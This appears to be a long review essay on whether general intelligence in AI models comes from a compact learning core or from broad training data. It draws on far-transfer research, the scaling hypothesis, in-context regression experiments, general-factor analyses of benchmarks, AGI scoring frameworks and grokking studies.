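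*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of many studies in which children received chess lessons, music lessons or training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The average benefits for other cognitive and academic skills were small to moderate, but they were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those with a control group that did some other engaging activity. Without such a group, the trained children may score higher simply because they received extra attention or expected to improve.

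Later reviews were more negative. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, say that skills transfer only within the trained domain and, at best, to similar ones. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, conclude that the overall effect of far transfer is zero, and that there is little or no real difference between types of training. They attribute the apparent successes to sampling error and other statistical artefacts, and complain that many researchers are still optimistic. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches the same conclusion about general cognitive training and performance in sport.

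These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that getting better at one mental task generally makes people better at others. They are compatible with a shared learning mechanism, because practice can add knowledge without changing the process that acquires it. For example, a programmer can use the same algorithm to train one neural network to play chess and another to translate Italian, but the chess network will know no Italian, however long it trains on chess.

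Working memory training is a more serious problem for the idea of a compact core. Chess lessons mainly teach chess, but people use working memory for almost every kind of reasoning, so training that enlarged it should improve reasoning broadly. One possible explanation for the lack of broad improvement is that people learn tricks for the training exercises, such as grouping digits, while their underlying capacity stays the same. In that case, a shared mechanism could exist but be difficult to improve through practice. The studies can't distinguish this possibility from there being no shared mechanism.

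A better test would measure how fast people learn rather than what they already know. If someone who has mastered several unrelated skills learns the next one no faster than a beginner, that would count against the idea of a mechanism that improves itself through use, but it wouldn't rule out a fixed learning algorithm.

### What the position predicts away from the training data

If the ensemble hypothesis is right, a system should do well on an unfamiliar problem when one of its existing abilities, or a combination of them, fits the problem. It should fail when the problem needs an ability it lacks, however well it does elsewhere. Its abilities should therefore be uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and below human level in others, in patterns unlike those seen in people.

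In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) tested a small neural network on puzzles so that they could control how the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. The puzzles resembled six-by-six Sudoku, with two to four extra rules drawn from a pool of 49. One such rule is that every number in one row is three more than the number below it in another, wrapping from six back to one. The network received the rules either as a short symbolic code or as two solved puzzles.

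The network solved 99% of the puzzles with the code and 95% with solved examples when the puzzles used new combinations of rules it had trained on. A harder test used rules whose components had never appeared together, such as a link between two columns when the training puzzles had linked only rows. On this test, the network did worse with the code than a version that received no information about the rules, but solved examples still helped.

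Gangloff and Hůla conclude that the network needed training puzzles that showed the relevant components together, and that neither its size nor the symbolic code was the main limit. This agrees with the ensemble hypothesis, since the network could rearrange familiar parts but often couldn't form a new one from a description. It also suggests that the coverage of the training data mattered more for this network than any general procedure it had learned. But the network had only about 1.1 million weights and was trained only on these puzzles, so a larger system with broader training might behave differently.

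Tests that allow only one attempt can't distinguish a general builder from a fixed collection of abilities, because both should fail on unfamiliar problems at first. Only the general builder should then improve with feedback.

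## The case that generality is learned from broad data

A network could learn a general mechanism for building skills. On this view, a simple training rule produces a complicated network, and general ability appears when the training data are varied enough.

### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

The view owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost to deep search, and the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says built-in knowledge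 always helps at first but holds progress back later.

Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries. He says they should build in only the methods that can discover such things, chiefly search and learning. He therefore favours a compact core in the sense of a short learning program, but expects the mind it produces to be enormously complicated.

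Sutton's examples support his advice about computing power better than they support a claim about generality. Deep Blue used a general method but could do little except play chess. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image.

The *scaling hypothesis* adds the claim about generality. Gwern Branwen set it out in *The scaling hypothesis* (2020), in response to GPT-3. On this view, intelligence is just simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a very large scale. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he wrote down much the same idea in 2017. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalls listing about seven things that mattered, including computing power, the quantity of data and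 a broad distribution of data. He thought clever new techniques mattered much less.

Sutton doesn't accept the argument for training ever larger language models, though people often cite him to support it. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he says these models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn by acting and seeing what happens to overtake them. He thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand. A new employee, for example, has to learn on the job what particular colleagues and clients like.

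Patel asked Sutton why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge wasn't necessarily bad, but had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers get locked into that approach. Amodei, by contrast, says that recent models that first learn from text and then practise by trial and error keep improving with more practice, on maths contests and many other tasks. This shows that the combination works, but not whether learning from experience alone would eventually go further.

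### Learning how to learn

The proposed mechanism is that predicting the next word across varied text requires a network to infer patterns from the preceding text. A network trained only on one company's invoices can predict well by memorising their layout. But the web contains many price lists, glossaries and invented codes that a network trained on it has not stored. To predict the later lines of such a document, the network has to work out the pattern from the earlier ones. Training strengthens whatever parts of the network do this, because it reduces errors on many kinds of text.

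In-context learning is then a second learning procedure, produced by training. Gwern argues that networks trained on many tasks acquire informative assumptions, and so need far fewer examples to learn the next task. Such a network can learn a new task using a familiar procedure.

Amodei believes he saw broader data improve generalisation between OpenAI's first two GPT models. The first trained on roughly a billion words of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it generalised better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern by a crude form of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. However, GPT-2 was also a much larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data.

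### How much variety is enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, isolated that effect by training small networks from scratch on nothing but linear regression. Each task has eight hidden numbers, w₁ to w₈. An example consists of eight inputs and an output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

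The network receives up to 16 examples of a task and predicts each output from the earlier examples. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different tasks in the training data while keeping the total at 128 million sequences of examples. They then tested the network on tasks whose hidden numbers were not in the training data.

They could calculate the best possible strategy for two different aims. The best strategy for the training tasks is *recognition*. It compares the examples with every task in the training set and averages the hidden numbers of those tasks, giving each task a weight proportional to

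exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the sum of the task's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the experiment. The best strategy for all tasks, including unseen ones, is *fitting*, which calculates the hidden numbers from the examples without using any list. If there is only one hidden number, the formula is

estimate of w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the training data contain only two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, and the new task is w = 2. The first example is x = 1, y = 2. Since w = 1 fits this far better than w = −1, recognition gives an estimate of 1. More examples can't help, because its average never goes above 1. Fitting gives 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 after the first example. If the second is x = 2, y = 4, the estimate rises to 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9.

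With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed as recognition would, very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to do better on new ones than recognition would. A sharper change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, further examples of the same tasks made the network behave more like recognition, while above it they made the network behave more like fitting, and it came close to the best possible performance on unseen tasks.

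Variety was therefore necessary, but it doesn't fully explain the result. Recognition gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks however many there are, so a learner that fully minimised its training error would have kept using it. Something in the network's design or training, its inductive bias, favoured the more general method. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and more or wider layers raised it.

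Sutton told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network learn a solution that generalises well rather than one that generalises badly. He attributes good generalisation to researchers who adjust their systems until they get it. But the regression networks moved towards the general solution even though their training objective favoured the less general one. Sutton could still reply that people chose the type of network.

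The unseen tasks are all straight-line problems like those in training, with the same kinds of input and noise and with hidden numbers drawn from the same distribution, though Raventós and colleagues describe the tasks as fundamentally new. The experiment shows that a network can learn a procedure for a whole family of tasks from a sample of them, but not that the procedure extends to another family, such as curves.

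### A core without the facts

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks training on internet text stores facts and, separately, builds circuits for reasoning and for learning from context. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, from October 2025, he proposes removing most of the facts to leave a *cognitive core*. He thinks models rely too much on stored facts and struggle with anything unlike the internet. People can't recite a long string of random numbers after reading it once, which Karpathy considers an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns.

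Karpathy guesses that a very good core could have about a billion parameters. It would detect when it needed an obscure fact and look it up, but would keep some basic knowledge, because nobody can think well while looking everything up. At 16 bits per parameter, a billion parameters take up two gigabytes, about 5,000 times as much as Chollet's 10,000 lines of code. The estimates are compatible because Karpathy means a small trained network, while Chollet means a short program that uses a separate store of knowledge.

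In a post on Willison's weblog, Karpathy explains why a compact core is hard to make. Demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so a model can't easily learn one without the other. He expects models to grow before they can shrink, because a large model is needed to help rewrite the data into a better form for a small one.

Models have shrunk since then. Patel considers gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, far better than the original GPT-4, which he says had over a trillion, at least 50 times as many. This suggests that GPT-4's abilities didn't require its size. It doesn't show that a model can reason without facts, because better training could have compressed both the facts and the reasoning into fewer parameters. A direct test would be to remove facts from a model and check whether it reasons as well as before about unfamiliar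 problems.

The regression experiment gives some indirect support to Karpathy's view. Larger networks needed a greater variety of tasks before they stopped relying on recognition, as one would expect if spare capacity encourages memorising. But language models' poor transfer to obscure programming languages, described earlier, suggests that reasoning and knowledge are hard to separate.

Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that knowledge gets in the way or that there is a single core. He says that if he were equally clever but knew far less, he would in effect be rather dumb. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests almost the opposite of a small core. He proposes that people generalise well because the brain is a vastly oversized network that learns from a small, diverse set of data in a way that prevents much memorising, though he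 rates this as unlikely. If the proposal is right, forgetting facts would help a model but making it smaller would not.

### The gap between models and children

The main objection to this position is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" despite learning from far more data. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made it in November 2025 in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. According to Patel, Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 110 million by the age of 15. The model's total is about 100,000 times larger, and would still be 10,000 times larger if the child heard ten times as many words.

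Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because that student seems to have a talent that extends beyond the contest. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, and that this may help explain why they do so well on tests but can alternate between the same two bugs when asked to fix a program.

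He thinks evolution could plausibly account for the difference in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent. People learn those well too, so he concludes that they probably have a better way of learning rather than a more complicated prior. This inference isn't secure, because a recent skill can draw on old abilities. Someone learning geometry, for instance, already has a sense of space that evolution may have helped to supply.

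Gwern examines several other explanations and finds none satisfactory. One is that children take in huge amounts of information through their senses, but he replies that most of it is redundant and that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence. Another is that children choose what to learn from, but he points out that they may watch the same video hundreds of times, and that he once spent weeks jumping into the first pit in a Mario game because he liked the sound.

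### What to count as experience

Defenders of the position reply that it is misleading to compare the number of words models and children learn from. Amodei points out that a language model starts with random weights, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning over a lifetime, so some of the trillions of words correspond to what evolution had already built into the baby's brain. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" for the same reason.

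Patel objects that evolution mainly supplied a way to acquire knowledge, since the genome is too small to hold the contents of a brain, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answers that pretraining also supplies a way to learn, because it builds the circuits for in-context learning. Even if he is right, this explains only why pretraining needs so much data. Once a model has been through its equivalent of evolution, it should learn new things from as little data as a child does.

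Amodei thinks models do roughly this within their context, which can be a million tokens long. On this view, the fair comparison is between what a person learns from new material and what a trained model learns when given the same material as input. Gwern thinks networks learn about as efficiently as people in such comparisons. He cites models that learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book, and networks trained on about as much data as a child receives. He also cites the video game experiment described earlier, although people kept a large advantage over the agent in it.

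In-context learning also differs from the way people learn over months or years, because what a model learns in context is temporary. The context does hold more detail than the weights. Patel calculates that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the context to working memory. Sutton wants systems to store what they learn on the job in their weights, which in-context learning doesn't do.

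Patel also asked Amodei why companies build training environments to teach models to use Slack and other software, if models can already learn during use. Amodei said Anthropic aimed to collect enough variety for the model to generalise, as had happened with text, rather than to cover every skill.

### Coverage and the edge of the familiar

If generality comes from broad data, out-of-distribution performance should depend on what the training data covers. A model should fail most often on problems unlike any it trained on, and training on similar problems should remove many of those failures. As coverage grew, fewer problems would be new to the models. A puzzle that one generation of models failed to solve could become routine for the next without any change in how they learn.

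The learned-learner mechanism implies the stronger claim that training on enough different tasks should also improve performance on tasks left out of training. Amodei told Patel that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements. Someone who thinks current models lack a core would expect them to fall short again on each new kind of task until the learning method changed.

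These predictions are hard to test on the largest models because outsiders rarely know what data the models were trained on. Defenders can attribute any failure to missing data, and critics can attribute any success to similar examples in the training set. A clearer test would extend the regression experiment to a family of tasks left out of training.

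## Do abilities rise and fall together?

Researchers can compare models' scores on many tests without knowing what the models were trained on. If one core solves problems in every domain, a system with a better core should do better at nearly everything, so scores on unrelated tests should rise and fall together. Researchers have found this pattern in both people and AI models, but it can also arise without a core.

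### How to extract a general factor

To look for a general factor, researchers can start with a table of scores that has one row for each person and one column for each test. They put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, which is 1 if the two sets of scores match exactly on this scale and about 0 if they are unrelated. Finally, they find the weighted sum of all the test scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is called the *first principal component*. It can serve as a general factor if all its weights are positive and it accounts for a large share of the total variation.

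When k tests all correlate with one another at r, and r isn't negative, the share is

share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60% of the variance in their standardised scores. It would account for 20% even if the tests were unrelated, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the variation that a test doesn't share with any other, such as measurement error.

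Psychologists have replicated Spearman's finding with many tests and populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95, and they predict educational attainment, job performance and health.

Spearman also found that the pattern was weaker among more able people. Hernández-Orallo describes an analysis in which the average correlation was 0.78 in a low-ability group but 0.47 in a normal-ability group. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that this is a statistical effect of scores tending to vary less in abler groups, which leaves less variation for a general factor to explain.

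### A general factor without a core

Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes the pattern. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how the pattern could exist without the capacity. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are N elements, people vary equally in the strength of each one, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If test A uses a fraction a of the elements and test B a fraction b, they share about N × a × b elements. Then

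correlation = Nab / √(Na × Nb) = √(ab)

If each test uses half of the elements, the correlation is 0.5. With eight elements, for example, one test might use elements 1 to 4 and another elements 3 to 6, so the tests share two of the four elements each uses.

By the earlier formula, the first component of ten such tests accounts for 55% of the variation, which is within the human range. Yet only about one element in 1,024 takes part in all ten tests. The general factor in this model is roughly the total strength of a person's elements, and no single mechanism corresponds to it.

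Thomson's model also explains why different sets of tests agree so closely. If two sets each contain 20 tests, and each test uses half of the elements, the sets' total scores correlate at 20/21, or about 0.95. This agreement shows that both sets measure the same total, but it doesn't show that the total is a single process.

Thomson's model needs elements that serve many purposes. If each test used only 1% of them, the correlation would fall to 0.01. The human results are therefore evidence against a mind made of independent specialists that each handle one kind of task, unless something else, such as health or schooling, affects all the specialists together. Thomson's model also has trouble explaining why far transfer fails. If practice strengthened the elements, about half of the gain on one test should carry over to another. The same problem arises for a single core that improves with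 practice.

Other explanations also don't require a single cause. According to *mutualism*, separate abilities help one another develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading teaches more words. According to *process overlap theory*, many tests depend on some of the same processes, such as control of attention, as well as on processes specific to each kind of test. A weakness in a shared process would then lower many scores at once.

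### AI models as test-takers

Researchers apply the method to AI by putting a model in each row of the table and a benchmark in each column. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an early analysis of 77 language models by Ruan and colleagues (2024). Krakauer cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found a general factor but preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because they thought it resembled accumulated knowledge and saw little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor across 156 models. Kearns and Krakauer also ran their own analyses.

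| Study | Models | Tests | Share for the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that tests share |

Most of the percentages are higher than the usual human figure, though they aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests. Models differ enormously in size and age, and anything that makes some of them better on all the tests will strengthen the factor. The higher percentages therefore don't mean that models have more of a core than people do.

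### Model size

Kearns used results from a public leaderboard of open models on 19 tasks, ranging from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that a model's size could predict, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it. The models shared only 64 architectures, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

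Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects size. When he built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, replaced the single factor with 72%. But this model also transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped rise of accuracy with size. A version with the transformation but without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor. Kearns also let the factors correlate, so a more general factor could still underlie them.

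Whether researchers should remove the effect of size depends on why larger networks are more capable. If they contain a better core, size is one of the causes of general ability, and removing its effect hides part of what defenders of a core want to find. If they merely have room for more separate skills, removing the effect of size eliminates a misleading influence. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

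### Release date and shared data

Newer models tend to be better at everything because their developers improve many things at once. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This shared trend alone would make the two sets of scores correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

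After Krakauer removed the average trend over time, scores on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.47. Across five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. A general factor therefore remains, but it could have other shared causes. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and most have a similar design. A model with cleaner data might improve at history, algebra and programming simply because the data contain better examples of all three.

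Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since its peak. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers specialising. The figure for the latest period was 64%, but it is very weak evidence because it came from only four models and four tests. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of eight models on four tests to remove any real connection between the tests, the largest component still exceeded 61% about one time in twenty. With only four models, chance would produce even higher figures.

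The earlier drop could be a sign of specialisation, but it comes from comparing two groups of only seven models each. Tests also become less informative as models approach full marks, which could weaken the factor for the reason Jensen gave. Hernández-Orallo had looked for a similar decline among more capable programs in a 2015 video game competition and in a set of very simple artificial worlds, and found none in either.

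After Krakauer removed the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlated negatively. He interprets this as trade-offs between abilities, which would be another sign of specialisation, but much of it follows from the arithmetic. The general factor in his data is close to a model's average score, and once that average is removed, a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. If the five tests were weighted equally and varied equally, the remaining correlations would have to average −0.25. Krakauer found an average of −0.24.

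In the remaining correlations, competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, while school arithmetic went with writing short programs. This pattern suggests that models have at least some narrower abilities beneath the general factor.

### Epoch's index and its second dimension

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cautions that release date and computing power affect these figures, because almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

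The strength of the correlations encouraged Epoch AI to combine the results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the index, each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that can take this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still receive comparable capability values if other models link their tests. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the distances between these values depend on the statistical assumptions, as with IQ. A ten-point gain at the top of the scale needn't be the same improvement as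 a ten-point gain lower down.

The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't show that there is only one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* therefore applies principal component analysis to the underlying scores. The first component accounts for about half the variation. Many models lacked some scores, and the analysis filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which may have affected the result.

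A second, much smaller component had borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at *agentic* tasks, in which a system carries out a series of actions on a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar correlations. A company that made its cars faster, safer and quieter every year would also create a general factor of car quality, even if different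 engineers made each improvement.

The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't become equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But specialised training could also improve other abilities, as Amodei says it does.

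One possible test is to give models an unusual task and see whether their scores correlate with the general factor. A strong correlation would favour the deep world, as long as the task really was unfamiliar to the models.

### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

Psychologists usually describe intelligence using more than one factor. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises a century of research on human tests, has general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use this theory to specify what an AI system would need to match a well-educated adult. They score ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

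| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Newer models have since replaced both, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two.

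GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, gaining six or more points each in mathematics, reasoning and auditory processing but none in speed or either kind of long-term memory. If one core drove every ability, the gains should have been more even. But part of the unevenness has other causes. The GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't process images or sound, so GPT-5's ten-point gain in vision and hearing partly reflects new kinds of input. Similarly, a model with fixed weights can't store what it learns from one conversation to the next, however well it reasons.

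A high total can hide such a gap. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, yet Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the full profile of scores. They also warn that strengths can disguise weaknesses. For example, a model may keep a whole codebase in its context because it can't remember the code from earlier sessions.

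Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a flat checklist. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a measure of how well the abilities cohere. A geometric mean, for instance, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5 would score zero overall because one of its abilities is at zero.

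The total is also a poor measure of how a system learns, because most of the points are for abilities that a model could have acquired from broad training data. The item closest to Chollet's definition, adaptation, requires the system to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. It is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 didn't earn that point.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

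The human hierarchy describes which test scores go together in people, and it may not hold for machines. For example, a person who repeats a long list of digits backwards has to hold the digits in mind, and people who do this well also tend to reason well. A language model can consult the whole list in its input at every step, so a perfect score is little evidence that it reasons well.

Krakauer's results suggest that human categories of ability may not match how machine abilities group together. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mathematics as one ability, but in Krakauer's data school arithmetic was grouped with programming, and competition mathematics with science. The data cover only 19 models, so this is a hint at most.

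*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims that a general factor in language models has nothing in common with the human one. It attributes the models' factor to correlations in training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and how software splits text into tokens. It presents this as a theorem, but the formula only lists the four influences and doesn't derive the conclusion. The paper also notes that eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test, and calculates the odds of this happening by chance as about 1 in 10¹²⁰. The calculation assumes that the models were guessing. The questions were more likely too easy, in which case the test can't reveal differences between the models.

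A weaker but more convincing objection is that researchers need to establish how abilities group in machines before they use human categories to explain a machine's successes and failures.

### Predicting performance from several abilities

We can test whether a single measure of general ability is enough by checking how well it predicts results on another task. Suppose model A scores 80 for reasoning and 40 for knowledge, while model B has the opposite scores. Both average 60, so the average predicts equal results on the new task. If that task depends 90% on reasoning and 10% on knowledge, weighting the two scores accordingly predicts 76 for A and 44 for B.

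Ruan and colleagues reduced their seven benchmarks to three components and used these to predict performance on more complex tasks. According to Kearns, they fitted the relationship to weaker models and then used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. These predictions were more accurate than those based on parameter count or training compute. Using three components gave the best results, even though the first accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

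Kearns tried to improve on Ruan's method. He withheld one of his 19 tasks at a time and estimated five abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to learn how scores on that task depended on the five abilities. His estimates predicted the top 20% more accurately than Ruan's method did.

The advantage of several dimensions suggests that models have some separate abilities, but the large first component shows that these abilities are far from independent. This pattern fits a collection of overlapping skills better than a single process with no specialised parts. We would also expect it from a general learner that had acquired different skills from different data.

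Neither method predicts performance on a completely new kind of task. Both need weaker models' scores on the task being predicted, and Kearns's withheld tasks came from the same collection as the others. The methods show that abilities measured on familiar benchmarks can forecast how stronger models will do on similar ones, but they don't show whether this holds for tasks that have little in common with the training data.

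## Do neural networks learn short rules that hold beyond their training data?

Researchers who train a small network on data they generated know exactly which inputs it has not seen, and they can sometimes work out from its weights what it has learned.

### From memorising to calculating

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on operations like this with 97 numbers instead of twelve. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

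In one run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for modular division. The network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps, but after 100,000 steps it still did little better than guessing on the other half. After about a million steps, it filled in almost all the missing entries correctly. They called this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation:

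1. For each number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is a frequency.
2. It combines the two numbers using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 for the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns.
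4. It adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and chooses the answer with the highest total.

For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the total for c = 17 is 5, because all five cosines are 1. For c = 18 the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. A frequency of 1 alone would hardly separate the two answers, because 17 would score 1 and 18 would score 0.998.

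The evidence for this mechanism is strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. They also found that the mechanism grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

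*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a related mechanism for modular multiplication. Earlier analyses found no tidy pattern in networks that learned this task because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition. The network converts multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3²⁺³, or 3⁵, which is 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric method again in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

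Networks can learn a rule without a delay between fitting their training data and generalising. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated the delay in networks trained on arithmetic and produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found it in linear regression.

The networks that learned modular addition found a compact rule, but the test sums came from the same table as the training sums, and every number appeared many times in training. A network for addition modulo 113 has no symbol for 114, and it would need more training to add modulo 59. Networks also failed to learn some rules that look short to a mathematician. Power and colleagues' networks only memorised their training examples of x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table.

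### A preference for simple functions

These networks had enough weights to memorise the training data, so something must have favoured the rule. Weight decay partly explains this. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed to learn the rule, compared with most other adjustments. But their million-step run didn't use it, which suggests that training somewhat favours simple rules even without weight decay.

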